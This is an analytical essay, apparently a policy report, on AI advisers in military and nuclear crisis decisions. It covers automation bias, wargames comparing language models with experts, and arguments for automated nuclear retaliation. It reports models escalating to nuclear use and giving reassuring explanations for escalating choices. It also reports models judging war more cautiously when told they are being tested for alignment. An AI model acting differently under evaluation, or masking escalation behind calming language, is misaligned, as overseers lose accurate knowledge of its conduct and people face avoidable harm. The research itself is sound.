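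Suppose that 950 of 1,000 simulated recommendations to attack are right, and that a cautious reviewer vetoes 190 of the justified attacks and 25 of the 50 mistaken ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to 78.5%. But the first leader in the earlier example thought a false response nine times as bad as a missed attack. By her values, the reviewer prevents 225 units of loss (25 × 9) and causes 190, so she should keep the reviewer.

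Her threshold leads to the same answer. Of the 215 attacks the reviewer vetoes, 190 (about 88%) were justified. She attacks only if the probability that the attack is justified is at least 90%, so a veto is enough to change her decision even though it is usually wrong.

A veto is useful only if the reviewer can at least somewhat distinguish justified attacks from mistaken ones, which probably requires information that the AI did not have or did not use. A merely cautious reviewer who vetoed a fifth of all recommendations at random would block 190 justified attacks and only ten mistaken ones, preventing 90 units of loss.

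Limiting the reviewer to vetoing attacks also prevents them from ordering one after wrongly dismissing the software's report of a sensor fault. Someone can reconsider a mistaken veto if there is time for another satellite pass, whereas a missile strike is irreversible. A veto cannot, however, correct the software when it misses a real attack or leaves negotiation off the list of options.

### Forming a view before seeing the advice

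Many proposals would have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, but the evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that such measures reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations did. But three measures of this kind failed to reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent.

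The order in which a doctor and an AI give their opinions may matter less than having both. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, doctors who gave their diagnosis before seeing the AI's were right 82% of the time and those who saw the AI's first were right 85% of the time, which was not a significant difference. In both groups, the AI then compared the two opinions and pointed out where they disagreed. Both groups did better than doctors using traditional resources (75%), but neither differed significantly from the AI alone (90%). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies that favoured considering both assessments together over handing the case from one to the other.

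Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. Berger and colleagues found that people who did so rejected two-thirds of the AI's corrections. They propose that a person and an AI judge the case separately, and that a second person who has not seen the AI's advice decide when the two disagree. This raised accuracy by 4.45 percentage points compared with giving people the advice. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where it was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where it was wrong. People who saw the advice and decided for themselves rejected 80% of the wrong answers in such disagreements.

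The most accurate procedure may therefore be the wrong one for a decision to attack. Suppose the AI recommends attacking 100 times and people respond at the rates Berger and colleagues measured. The table compares three procedures, including a stricter one in which any disagreement stops the attack. The net benefit is the harm prevented minus the harm caused, counting each missed attack as one unit.

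| Procedure | Mistaken attacks stopped | Justified attacks blocked | Net benefit if both errors are equally bad | Net benefit if a mistaken attack is four times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person sees the advice and decides | 10.4 | 13.9 | −3.5 | +27.7 |
| A second person breaks ties | 6.1 | 6.1 | 0 | +18.3 |
| Any disagreement stops the attack | 13 | 21 | −8 | +31 |

The tie-breaker is best if the errors are equally bad, and worst if a mistaken attack is four times as bad as the other error. None of the ten datasets involved attacks, so the figures only illustrate how the ranking can reverse. A government choosing between these procedures has to decide how bad each error is before it looks at accuracy.

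### Tracing claims to their sources

Showing people the evidence has better support than most remedies, provided they can check it quickly. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on correct ones. An explanation without sources can make people more likely to rely on a wrong answer, because a language model can argue convincingly for one. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out.

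The court assistant met that condition because finding the date of a debtor's last payment in about 55 pages takes a while, but checking a quoted line takes seconds. Students with the assistant made 47% fewer errors on the requirement that involved this date. They improved very little at comparing the sum requested with the original complaint, the one requirement where the assistant didn't make it easier to be accurate.

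Links of this kind might have exposed the false report about the Chinese ship. They would have helped little in the case of the school in Minab, because they would have led the reviewer to the outdated database entry.

### Systems that sometimes decline to advise

If a system gave advice only when it was likely to be right, people would have fewer mistakes to catch. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to such a system in a series of personal finance decisions. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of its advice than of the advice from a system that always answered, apparently because they found it less tiring. People who did not consider themselves experts tended to accept less.

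The advice in this experiment was always appropriate, so accepting more of it was an improvement. With a system that is sometimes wrong, the same effect could make experts follow more bad advice. Senior officials and commanders probably see themselves as experts, and might take a system's occasional silence as proof that its answers are reliable.

The system also needs a way to determine when to stay silent. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, on questions that included some about long documents and some about detecting deception. Using each side's confidence to choose which answer to accept raised accuracy only from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3%.

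People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, which limited the possible improvement. Still, picking the correct answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to about 78%. The method did not come close to this because the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. A missile-warning system with the same fault would select the wrong alarms for human review and stay confident about others that were false.

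### Consulting several advisers

A leader could also ask several AI systems for advice, as some writers on military strategy propose. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from AI models that were each right 70% of the time. People predicted a person's income, and whether someone would want a second date, more accurately with three AI advisers than with one. Having three advisers instead of one made no significant difference when they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. Five advisers were not significantly better than one in any of the three tasks.

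People found it hard to resist advisers that agreed with one another. In the income task, people whose first answer was right kept it only 21% of the time when all three AIs wrongly disagreed with them, but 60% of the time when one AI agreed with them. A 3–2 split among five advisers did not improve people's accuracy, and some participants said disagreement among the advisers confused them.

A dissenting adviser is useful, but people would soon ignore a program told to object to everything. Useful dissent requires advisers that make different mistakes, and one way to achieve this is to mix people with AIs. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of several people and several AIs were the most accurate, because their mistakes tended to cancel out.

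### Training and institutional change

Professional expertise does not reliably protect people from following wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model was wrong. Berger and colleagues found that people who were better at a task also made more accurate decisions with AI advice, but were not systematically better at telling good advice from bad. Neither the West Point experiment nor the court trial, which gave every student 80 minutes of training, can isolate the effect of training.

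Training that only warns reviewers about automation bias could do harm, because a reviewer who becomes suspicious of all advice will catch more mistakes but also reject more correct recommendations. Training should cover both accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice, and tell reviewers afterwards which errors they made. Militaries could also slip cases with known answers into a reviewer's normal work and record how often the reviewer catches mistakes and how often they reject correct recommendations. That would work for identifying vehicles or checking cargo reports, where examples are plentiful, but for decisions about war they would have to rely on simulations.

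Proposals for decisions on the use of force go beyond training individuals. In 2018, after an inquiry criticised the British government's case for invading Iraq, the Ministry of Defence published a handbook that encourages staff of any rank to challenge a plan. It recommends outside opinions, wargames and red teams, whose job is to attack a plan's assumptions. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, has recommended offering leaders a short expert briefing just before they make a high-stakes decision that depends on AI-assisted intelligence. Other proposals include recording who used AI at each stage and having allies with their own intelligence question the recommendation.

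These ideas rest mainly on experience with human error, and there is little experimental evidence that they improve AI-assisted decisions about war. A challenge can also make an estimate worse. In 1976 a group of outside experts known as Team B disputed the CIA's assessment of Soviet military power, and the agency revised it, but much of what Team B claimed later proved exaggerated. Red teams should therefore be judged like any other reviewer, including by how often they talk leaders out of a correct assessment. They also need time, so they are better suited to a blockade that lasts weeks than to an alarm that allows four minutes.

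## Wargames that compare language models with human experts

Having a person make the final decision changes the outcome only if the software would have chosen differently. Researchers can't test what a language model would choose in a real crisis, so they use wargames, simulations in which players take the roles of decision-makers in a conflict. In most of these games, the models play the leaders, so the results give some idea of what might happen if models made strategic decisions, but a much weaker idea of what would happen if they advised human leaders.

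### The first simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues simulated eight fictional nations interacting for 14 days. In each run, one model played all eight nations, choosing each day from 27 actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. The researchers ran five models ten times each in three scenarios (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack). They scored each action for severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

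Every model escalated at first, and none de-escalated significantly over the two weeks, but the models differed greatly. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, and about 0.2% of its actions were nuclear. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons in any scenario. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm chose nuclear actions about 7% of the time. Its output once included the reasoning "We have it! Let's use it." No people played this game, so the results do not show whether humans would have been more restrained under the same rules.

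### Where models and people chose alike

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added human players in *Human vs. Machine*. They recruited 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game separately, 80 times for each set-up. In each game, one model simulated the discussion of a six-person team.

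For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the human teams chose them. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. With only 48 human teams, the study could easily have missed moderate differences. These counts also treat all actions as equally important, so a model that differed from the experts only on whether to open fire would still match them on 20 actions. GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it was also more likely than the other two models to fire at the Chinese vessels.

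GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were all more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the new weapon for automated targeting. Simulating a discussion made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive, which brought them closer to the human teams.

The human teams were less likely than the models to follow a de-escalatory first move with an aggressive second move. The chance was 65% for the human teams, 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The advisers simulated by the models also rarely disagreed with one another, and it made no significant difference whether the researchers described them all as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths.

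In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models with graduate students in the United States. Groups of students played governments, companies or other organisations in simulations about the Arctic, the Middle East, Taiwan and an American wildfire. Each round, every group chose one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The models received the same briefings and menus.

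In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% (Grok) to 54% (Gemini) of the time. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. This was about the level expected by chance, since picking at random from three to six options would match the students' choice 17% to 33% of the time. However, the number of choices compared suggests that only one group of students played each role, in which case there is no way to tell how often different groups of people would have agreed with each other.

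Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Yet the models' explanations emphasised stability, cooperation and reducing risk. A leader who focused more on an AI adviser's reassuring language than on the recommended action might not notice the escalation.

### Nuclear crises between newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. Both sides' actions took effect at the same time. The side that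 escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Accidents sometimes made a nuclear-level action more severe than the model had chosen, and the rival could not tell that it was an accident.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. The 95% figure counts every game that reached "Limited Nuclear Use" or a more severe option, but two of the more severe options are only threats. Payne mentions three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If these occurred in three separate games that ended without a nuclear strike, nuclear weapons were used in 17 of the 21 games (81%), which is still very high.

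| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached limited nuclear use or a more severe option | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a strategic nuclear threat or worse | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

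Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic nuclear war, and it did so once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a less severe nuclear option.

GPT-5.2's behavior also changed the most between scenarios. In games without a deadline, it typically went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. With a deadline, it crossed the nuclear-use threshold every time. Payne attributes the change mainly to time pressure, but acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario. This is a serious problem because the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming briefings. One stated that "the side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate" and that the side that hesitated faced annihilation. A model that struck first may have been responding more to the briefing than to the deadline.

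No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which Payne calls puzzling and somewhat alarming. A simple explanation is that, under the rules, a side that conceded while its rival pressed on would lose territory, and the scoring included damage to armed forces but not civilian deaths. In the threshold formula, this means the game put only a small penalty on a needless nuclear strike, so a player who wanted only to win would have had a low threshold for launching one. Models did choose 45 times to return all their forces to their pre-crisis positions. Payne scores this option as neutral, but in many real crises it would be a major de-escalation.

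### Whether the model or the game causes escalation

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game that went very differently. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had AI players manage a border dispute between two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue. The players set their own goals and wrote their own moves. They avoided war, and avoided it again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave Red the explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms.

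League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes from the goals in a game. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame the text models train on, because it contains far more about coercion and deterrence than about de-escalation. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, both left goals open and did not use a menu of moves, so they cannot tell which change mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only who sets the goals and whether the moves come from a menu.

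Different models behave differently in the same game, so the game alone cannot explain their behavior. In Payne's scenario about the credibility of an alliance, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without going beyond hints about nuclear weapons, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat and ended in 16 turns. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts and found that Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per conflict, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The model a government chooses therefore affects how much civilian harm its AI adviser tends to accept.

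A few words in the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues with a small Mistral model and tried two changes that any user could make. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its wording is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. Having the model write down ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%. The number of nuclear actions fell from about six across ten simulations to none.

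Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that the escalation in the earlier games was not inevitable, at least for this model. But if users can reduce escalation this easily, they can probably also increase it by accident. Lamparth and colleagues found that giving GPT-3.5 the president's three priorities, including avoiding escalation, made it more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels. The language in which the instructions are written may matter too. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's games were in English and asks whether cultural associations in other languages could strengthen a model's restraint.

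Telling a model that it is being tested can change its answer. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost, and collected 12,800 ratings. Half of the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average rating was 20.7 without this sentence and 7.3 with it, and every model's average fell.

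The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the ratings, from the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models without it to civilian deaths for 12 with it. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success and domestic support. They did not consistently give more weight to civilian deaths. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceptive. But a defence ministry that tells a model it is being tested for safety could approve an adviser that behaves differently in use, so it should run the same tests with and without the announcement.

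### When less escalation is worse

Most of these studies treat a lower escalation score as an improvement, but a government also has to protect its people and allies, which sometimes requires raising an alert, sending forces or fighting back. The scoring system that Rivera and colleagues devised gives a military build-up the same points whether it deters an invasion or provokes one, and a nation that let an invader take its territory could get an excellent score. Elbaum and Panter, who used the same system, acknowledge that it does not measure whether nations achieved their objectives.

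Payne's games show how predictable restraint can be a disadvantage. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually promised restraint and kept its promise, so its rivals expected no strong response and escalated. It lost all four of these games against other models. The rules exaggerated the disadvantage by rewarding whoever escalated further, but a real adversary might also take advantage of a government that never responds.

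A model can be too cautious as well as too aggressive. If the chance of an attack is 95%, a model that always recommends waiting fails a leader who would respond at 90%, and one that always recommends responding fails a leader who would wait for 98%. A better test would include both real attacks and false alarms, state how bad each error is, count how often the model makes each one, and reward escalation when the scenario justifies it.

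### From players to leaders

Nobody dies or loses office because of a wargame. This lack of real consequences affects human players as well as models, and League and Dawson think games give players a strong bias towards action. A model that matches experts in a game therefore may not match what the same experts would do in a real crisis. The experts whom Lamparth and colleagues recruited were also playing advisers to a president, and experience as an official or an academic differs from experience as a head of government.

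Researchers could compare models with real leaders instead. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares the choices of eight models in a game about Greenland with records of how states behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers between 1945 and 2015. However, models may have read about the crises and may repeat what happened. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic games in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game. For nuclear war, researchers have no record to compare. Payne adds that the human taboo on using nuclear weapons may look stronger than it is, because every nuclear crisis so far has ended without their use.

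Running the same game more times does not solve these problems. It gives a more precise average for one model, but it cannot reveal a bias that affects every run. The average also goes out of date quickly. Payne published his results in February 2026 and expected newer versions to soon replace the models he tested. By September, Chupilkin had published results for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. Newer models do not necessarily behave more like people, since GPT-4o matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did.

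An adviser also has less influence than a decision-maker. Suppose that officials acting alone would order a strike in 10% of crises, that a model would recommend one in 60%, and that their choices are independent. If officials follow a third of the advice that contradicts their first view, they will switch to a strike in 18% of crises and decide against one in about 1%. They would then strike in about 27% of crises, which is well below the model's 60% but nearly three times their rate without it. A wargame in which only models play can estimate how often a model would recommend a strike, but not how often officials would follow the advice, which could be anywhere from almost never to almost always.

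### Games with a human and an AI adviser

Few published experiments test this combination. In *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, Pozniak and Sania (2026) screened 79,954 records, mostly titles and abstracts, for research that evaluates AI in foreign-policy decisions, and found 12 papers. They argue that multiple-choice tests can be useful for narrow tasks but are misleading as a measure of overall diplomatic judgment. They want evaluators to divide foreign-policy work into smaller tasks, test each one separately, and have people combine the results.

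Several games come close to testing an AI adviser but leave out some part of the arrangement:

- In Jaffer and Jones (2024), in *Artificial Instinct*, a committee of people and GPT-4 managed the same Taiwan crisis at the same time, but separately.
- In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), the researchers described the model's role either as adviser to a president or as an automated decision-maker whose word was final. No human president received the advice.
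- In the 2023 games for CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the players had at least ten years of national security experience. The researchers varied how much the players knew about a rival's use of AI.
- In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), defence attachés from NATO countries faced an AI-powered opponent in an Arctic crisis, and experts judged whether it behaved as Russia might.

In a US Army War College game, a team advised by GPT-4o adopted the model's flawed plan, but the game involved only one team and had no comparison group. The aircraft experiment that Kahn and colleagues repeated with cadets included the necessary comparisons but did not involve a crisis.

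A proper test would randomly assign experienced teams to play the same crisis with an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser. The model would also play alone, so that researchers could see whether the teams moved towards its choices. Some teams would receive sound advice and others unsound advice, with both kinds including some advice that favoured force and some that favoured restraint. The results would show whether people reject a model's bad recommendations while still accepting its good ones.

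An experiment comparing teams with and without AI advice would be expensive because it would need many experts. Lamparth and colleagues assembled 48 teams. If researchers split that many evenly between the two groups, and 30% of the teams without AI ordered a strike, they would have about an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI advice raised the share to about 70%. To have the same chance of detecting a rise to 50%, they would need about 93 teams in each group, or more than 800 experts at the same team size. *The Prompt War* gives a similar reason for testing models without people, which is that researchers cannot run games that mix the two often enough to find out systematically what influences the AI's choices. Governments that already hold regular crisis exercises could reduce the cost by randomly giving some teams an AI adviser and pooling the results over several years, although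 the models would change in the meantime.

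## The case for automated nuclear threats without a human decision

Deterrence means discouraging an opponent by threatening to punish it. People's freedom to refuse to act can weaken that threat, even though advocates of human involvement see this freedom as a safeguard. A leader who threatens a nuclear strike on another nuclear-armed state may not want to carry it out when the moment comes, because the other state would strike back. An opponent who understands this may ignore the threat.

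Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining during the Cold War, argued that a machine could remove doubt about whether a threat would be carried out. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, quotes him on a "little black box" that launches automatically if the opponent takes a particular action. The more automatic the response, Schelling wrote, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". The usual comparison is with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

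### A game with an island

Suppose the head of state in the blockade scenario threatens a nuclear strike if her rival seizes a disputed island. The numbers below are invented and show how good or bad each outcome is for each side.

| Outcome | Rival | Head of state |
|---|---|---|
| Rival stays away, no launch | 0 | 0 |
| Rival seizes the island, no launch | +10 | −10 |
| Rival seizes the island, launch | −1,000 | −1,000 |
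| Rival stays away, launch by mistake | −1,000 | −1,000 |

Once the rival's troops have landed, launching would raise her loss from 10 to 1,000, so she does nothing. The rival expects this and takes the island. If she has instead switched on a system that will certainly launch if his troops land, and he knows it, he gets 0 by staying away and −1,000 by invading. He stays away because she can no longer choose not to launch.

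The rival does not need to be certain of a launch to be deterred. If he thinks the chance of a launch is q, seizing the island is worth 10 × (1 − q) − 1,000 × q to him, which is negative once q is above about 1%. This helps the case for automation, because a system he only half believes in would still deter him. But a human threat can also work if he sees a 1% chance that she would launch out of anger. Johnson cites research on revenge that explains why leaders readily commit to retaliation that looks irrational.

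If the rival stays away but the system mistakes a research rocket for an attack, nobody can stop the launch, and both sides lose 1,000. If the chance of such a mistake during the crisis is f, her expected loss from automation is 1,000 × f, so automation is better than losing the island only if f is below 1%. With a daily risk of one in 10,000, a 30-day crisis has a total risk of about 0.3% and an expected loss of 3, which she might accept. With a daily risk of one in 1,000, the expected loss is about 30, three times the value of the island. Nobody could measure the error rate well enough to know which daily risk was right. Her calculation also leaves out the losses to the rival and everyone else.

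### How British MPs and the public responded

*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more effective. Joshua Schwartz, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Michael Horowitz, who helped to design the aircraft experiment, surveyed 800 members of the British public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024.

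Participants read that Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, had invaded Estonia in 2030. As a fellow NATO member, Britain is bound to help defend Estonia. Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other, an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected the NATO action. British and American intelligence had confirmed that this system was on. Each member of the public read one version, while the MPs read both in random order.

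In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of a Russian launch by 12.3 percentage points and that of an accidental launch by over 13 points. The share of people who strongly opposed crossing Putin's line rose from 10.9% to 20%. Because a real system might have an override, the second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision. Automation still made the threat more credible, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

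The MPs' results come from *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the paper. It includes a vaguer threat, in which Putin warned NATO not to strike but did not mention nuclear weapons.

| MPs' average response | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, Putin decides | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line (seven-point scale) | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
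| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

MPs were about nine percentage points less likely, or roughly ten of the 117, to support crossing the line when the threat was automated. But they did not think a launch was significantly more likely. This fits poorly with Schelling's argument that automation works by making the threat more believable.

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, and may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. But being less sure of a 39% estimate does not change the expected loss, so this explanation works only if MPs dislike uncertainty for its own sake. MPs may also have expected that pointing to an unprecedented machine would make it easier to justify backing down to voters. Johnson similarly suggests that leaders lose less face when the danger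 comes from something outside both sides' control.

Automated threats were probably at their most persuasive in the surveys, because participants learned from their own side's intelligence agencies that the threat was in place. Even so, between 42% and 47% of the first public sample supported crossing the line. People who reasoned like the rival in the game would have backed down at a 1% chance of launch. Many participants must therefore have cared about more than the immediate losses, perhaps including NATO's promise to Estonia.

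In their August 2026 summary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe changes of 9 to 13 percentage points as "meaningful but modest". They do not recommend automation. They conclude that the danger is real because the possible advantages might tempt a state that is losing a conventional war or fears a strike on its leaders. They advise NATO governments to rehearse their response to an automated nuclear threat and never to build such a system themselves, given the risks of malfunction, hacking, automation bias and escalation.

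### The argument from speed

Another, defensive case for automation rests on shrinking warning times. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) points out that Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might cut it to six minutes. If an enemy thinks it can destroy the American leadership before anyone gives an order, the threat of retaliation may not deter it.

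Lowther and McGiffin's fuller proposal, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024), is meant to improve the president's judgment as well as save time. A president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the warning, review the options and decide, and presidents do not take part in the exercises that would prepare them. Under the proposal, each new president would work through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the chosen response that best matched the attack. In automatic mode, which a president could switch on during a crisis and announce to the enemy, the system would carry out that response by itself.

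A decision made calmly over several days could well be better than one made in eight minutes by someone who has never practised. But manual mode keeps most of that benefit, because the president can still consult the earlier decision. It also lets the president abandon that decision if it no longer fits the situation, as the leader in the earlier example would need to do after her rival offered to settle.

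Lowther and McGiffin would guard against errors by requiring several algorithms of different designs to agree, with a person stepping in if they don't. If three algorithms each recognised 95% of real attacks independently of the others, all three would recognise only about 86% of them. In the other 14%, a person would still have to decide, with less time than before.

In *Whither Skynet?* (2019), Luke O'Brien, an analyst of weapons of mass destruction, disputes that warning times have changed so much. He notes that hypersonic glide vehicles, which separate from a rocket and manoeuvre towards the target, are slower than ordinary intercontinental missiles over long distances. They are harder to track but can give leaders more time. Submarines could already fire cruise missiles at Washington during the Cold War.

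Orders could also be sent quickly decades ago. In a 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, said that an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and he thought this left enough time even if the leaders took more than ten minutes to decide. Automating such a system further would save time mainly by removing the leaders' deliberation.

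### What the Soviet Perimeter system did

Supporters and critics of automation both cite Perimeter, a Soviet system often called the Dead Hand. RAND, an American research organisation, describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. The more detailed evidence suggests that the launch process still involved a person.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives the fullest account of the Soviet Perimeter system. In peacetime, the Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The preliminary command that made them ready to retaliate also gave a reserve command post conditional authority to launch. The post first had to confirm that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that it had lost contact with both the political leadership and the General Staff's main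 command centre. It could then launch Perimeter's command missiles, which would transmit the launch order directly to the surviving silos.

The extent of the post crew's discretion is unknown. Podvig writes that Soviet officials in the 1980s discussed an automatic mode, which they would switch on in a crisis and announce to the enemy. The idea did not get enough support, and the system never operated that way. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, even if the leadership were dead.

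The Soviet insiders whom Hines and colleagues interviewed contradict one another. Korobushin said in 1992 that Perimeter could launch every remaining missile without anyone pushing a button, though only after someone had activated it in a crisis. The missile designer Viktor Surikov said in 1993 that his team had designed an automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that two senior officials had approved it. But he said Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev rejected the trigger on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized". Surikov's version is more convincing because it agrees with the documents Podvig cites, but neither account shows how Perimeter works today. A former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that it still functions and that Russia has improved it.

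In Podvig's account, Perimeter also gave leaders a reason to wait. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if she dies has less need to fire on an uncertain warning. According to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*, the United States had a similar system of rockets that could broadcast launch orders, and it also required a human decision.

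### Forces that can survive an attack

A state whose forces can survive a first strike does not have to respond within minutes. In the earlier threshold formula, the leader who thought a false response nine times as bad as a missed attack had a threshold of 90%. If submarines at sea guarantee that she can retaliate tomorrow, not responding immediately to a real attack does much less harm. If it does a tenth as much, her threshold rises to 9 / (9 + 0.1), or about 99%, and she can wait for explosions to confirm the attack.

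Podvig argues that Soviet planners reasoned this way. One document assumed that only about 15% of mobile missile launchers would survive an American attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. But survivable forces reduce the pressure only if leaders trust them, and Surikov gave a conflicting account, saying that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted their systems could ride out an attack and preferred to strike first.

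Lowther and McGiffin accept that stronger retaliatory forces are an alternative, but object that the country would have to absorb a first strike, which would kill many people and perhaps its leaders. An automatic launch would not save those people from missiles already in flight, although it might destroy some the enemy had not yet fired. O'Brien suggests cheaper ways to protect command, such as mobile command posts, an aircraft that can refuel in the air to keep the president safe for longer, and sealed letters telling submarine crews what to do if the government is gone.

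### Errors that nobody can take back

An automatic system would have to work when its information was at its worst. O'Brien notes that, besides deceiving the sensors, an enemy will attack satellites and communications once a war starts. Programs that win at Go always have the correct position of every piece, but a launch system's sensor data might be false. A person could misread the same data, but could also decide that the evidence was too poor to act on.

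People can also decide not to retaliate after a real explosion. Podvig writes that Soviet leaders might not have responded to a single missile or even a single nuclear detonation, presumably because they would have taken it for an accident. The system in the Estonia scenario would launch at the first sign of a NATO strike, even if a pilot had carried it out by mistake.

Hackers might trigger or disable such a system. *Out of the Loop Again* cites wargames in which some groups of experts could exploit a cyber weakness in the other side's nuclear command. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of those groups launched a nuclear attack. If a launch system depended entirely on software, an enemy would have more reason to look for such weaknesses, and the system's owner would have more reason to fear that someone had found one.

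### Whether opponents would know or believe it

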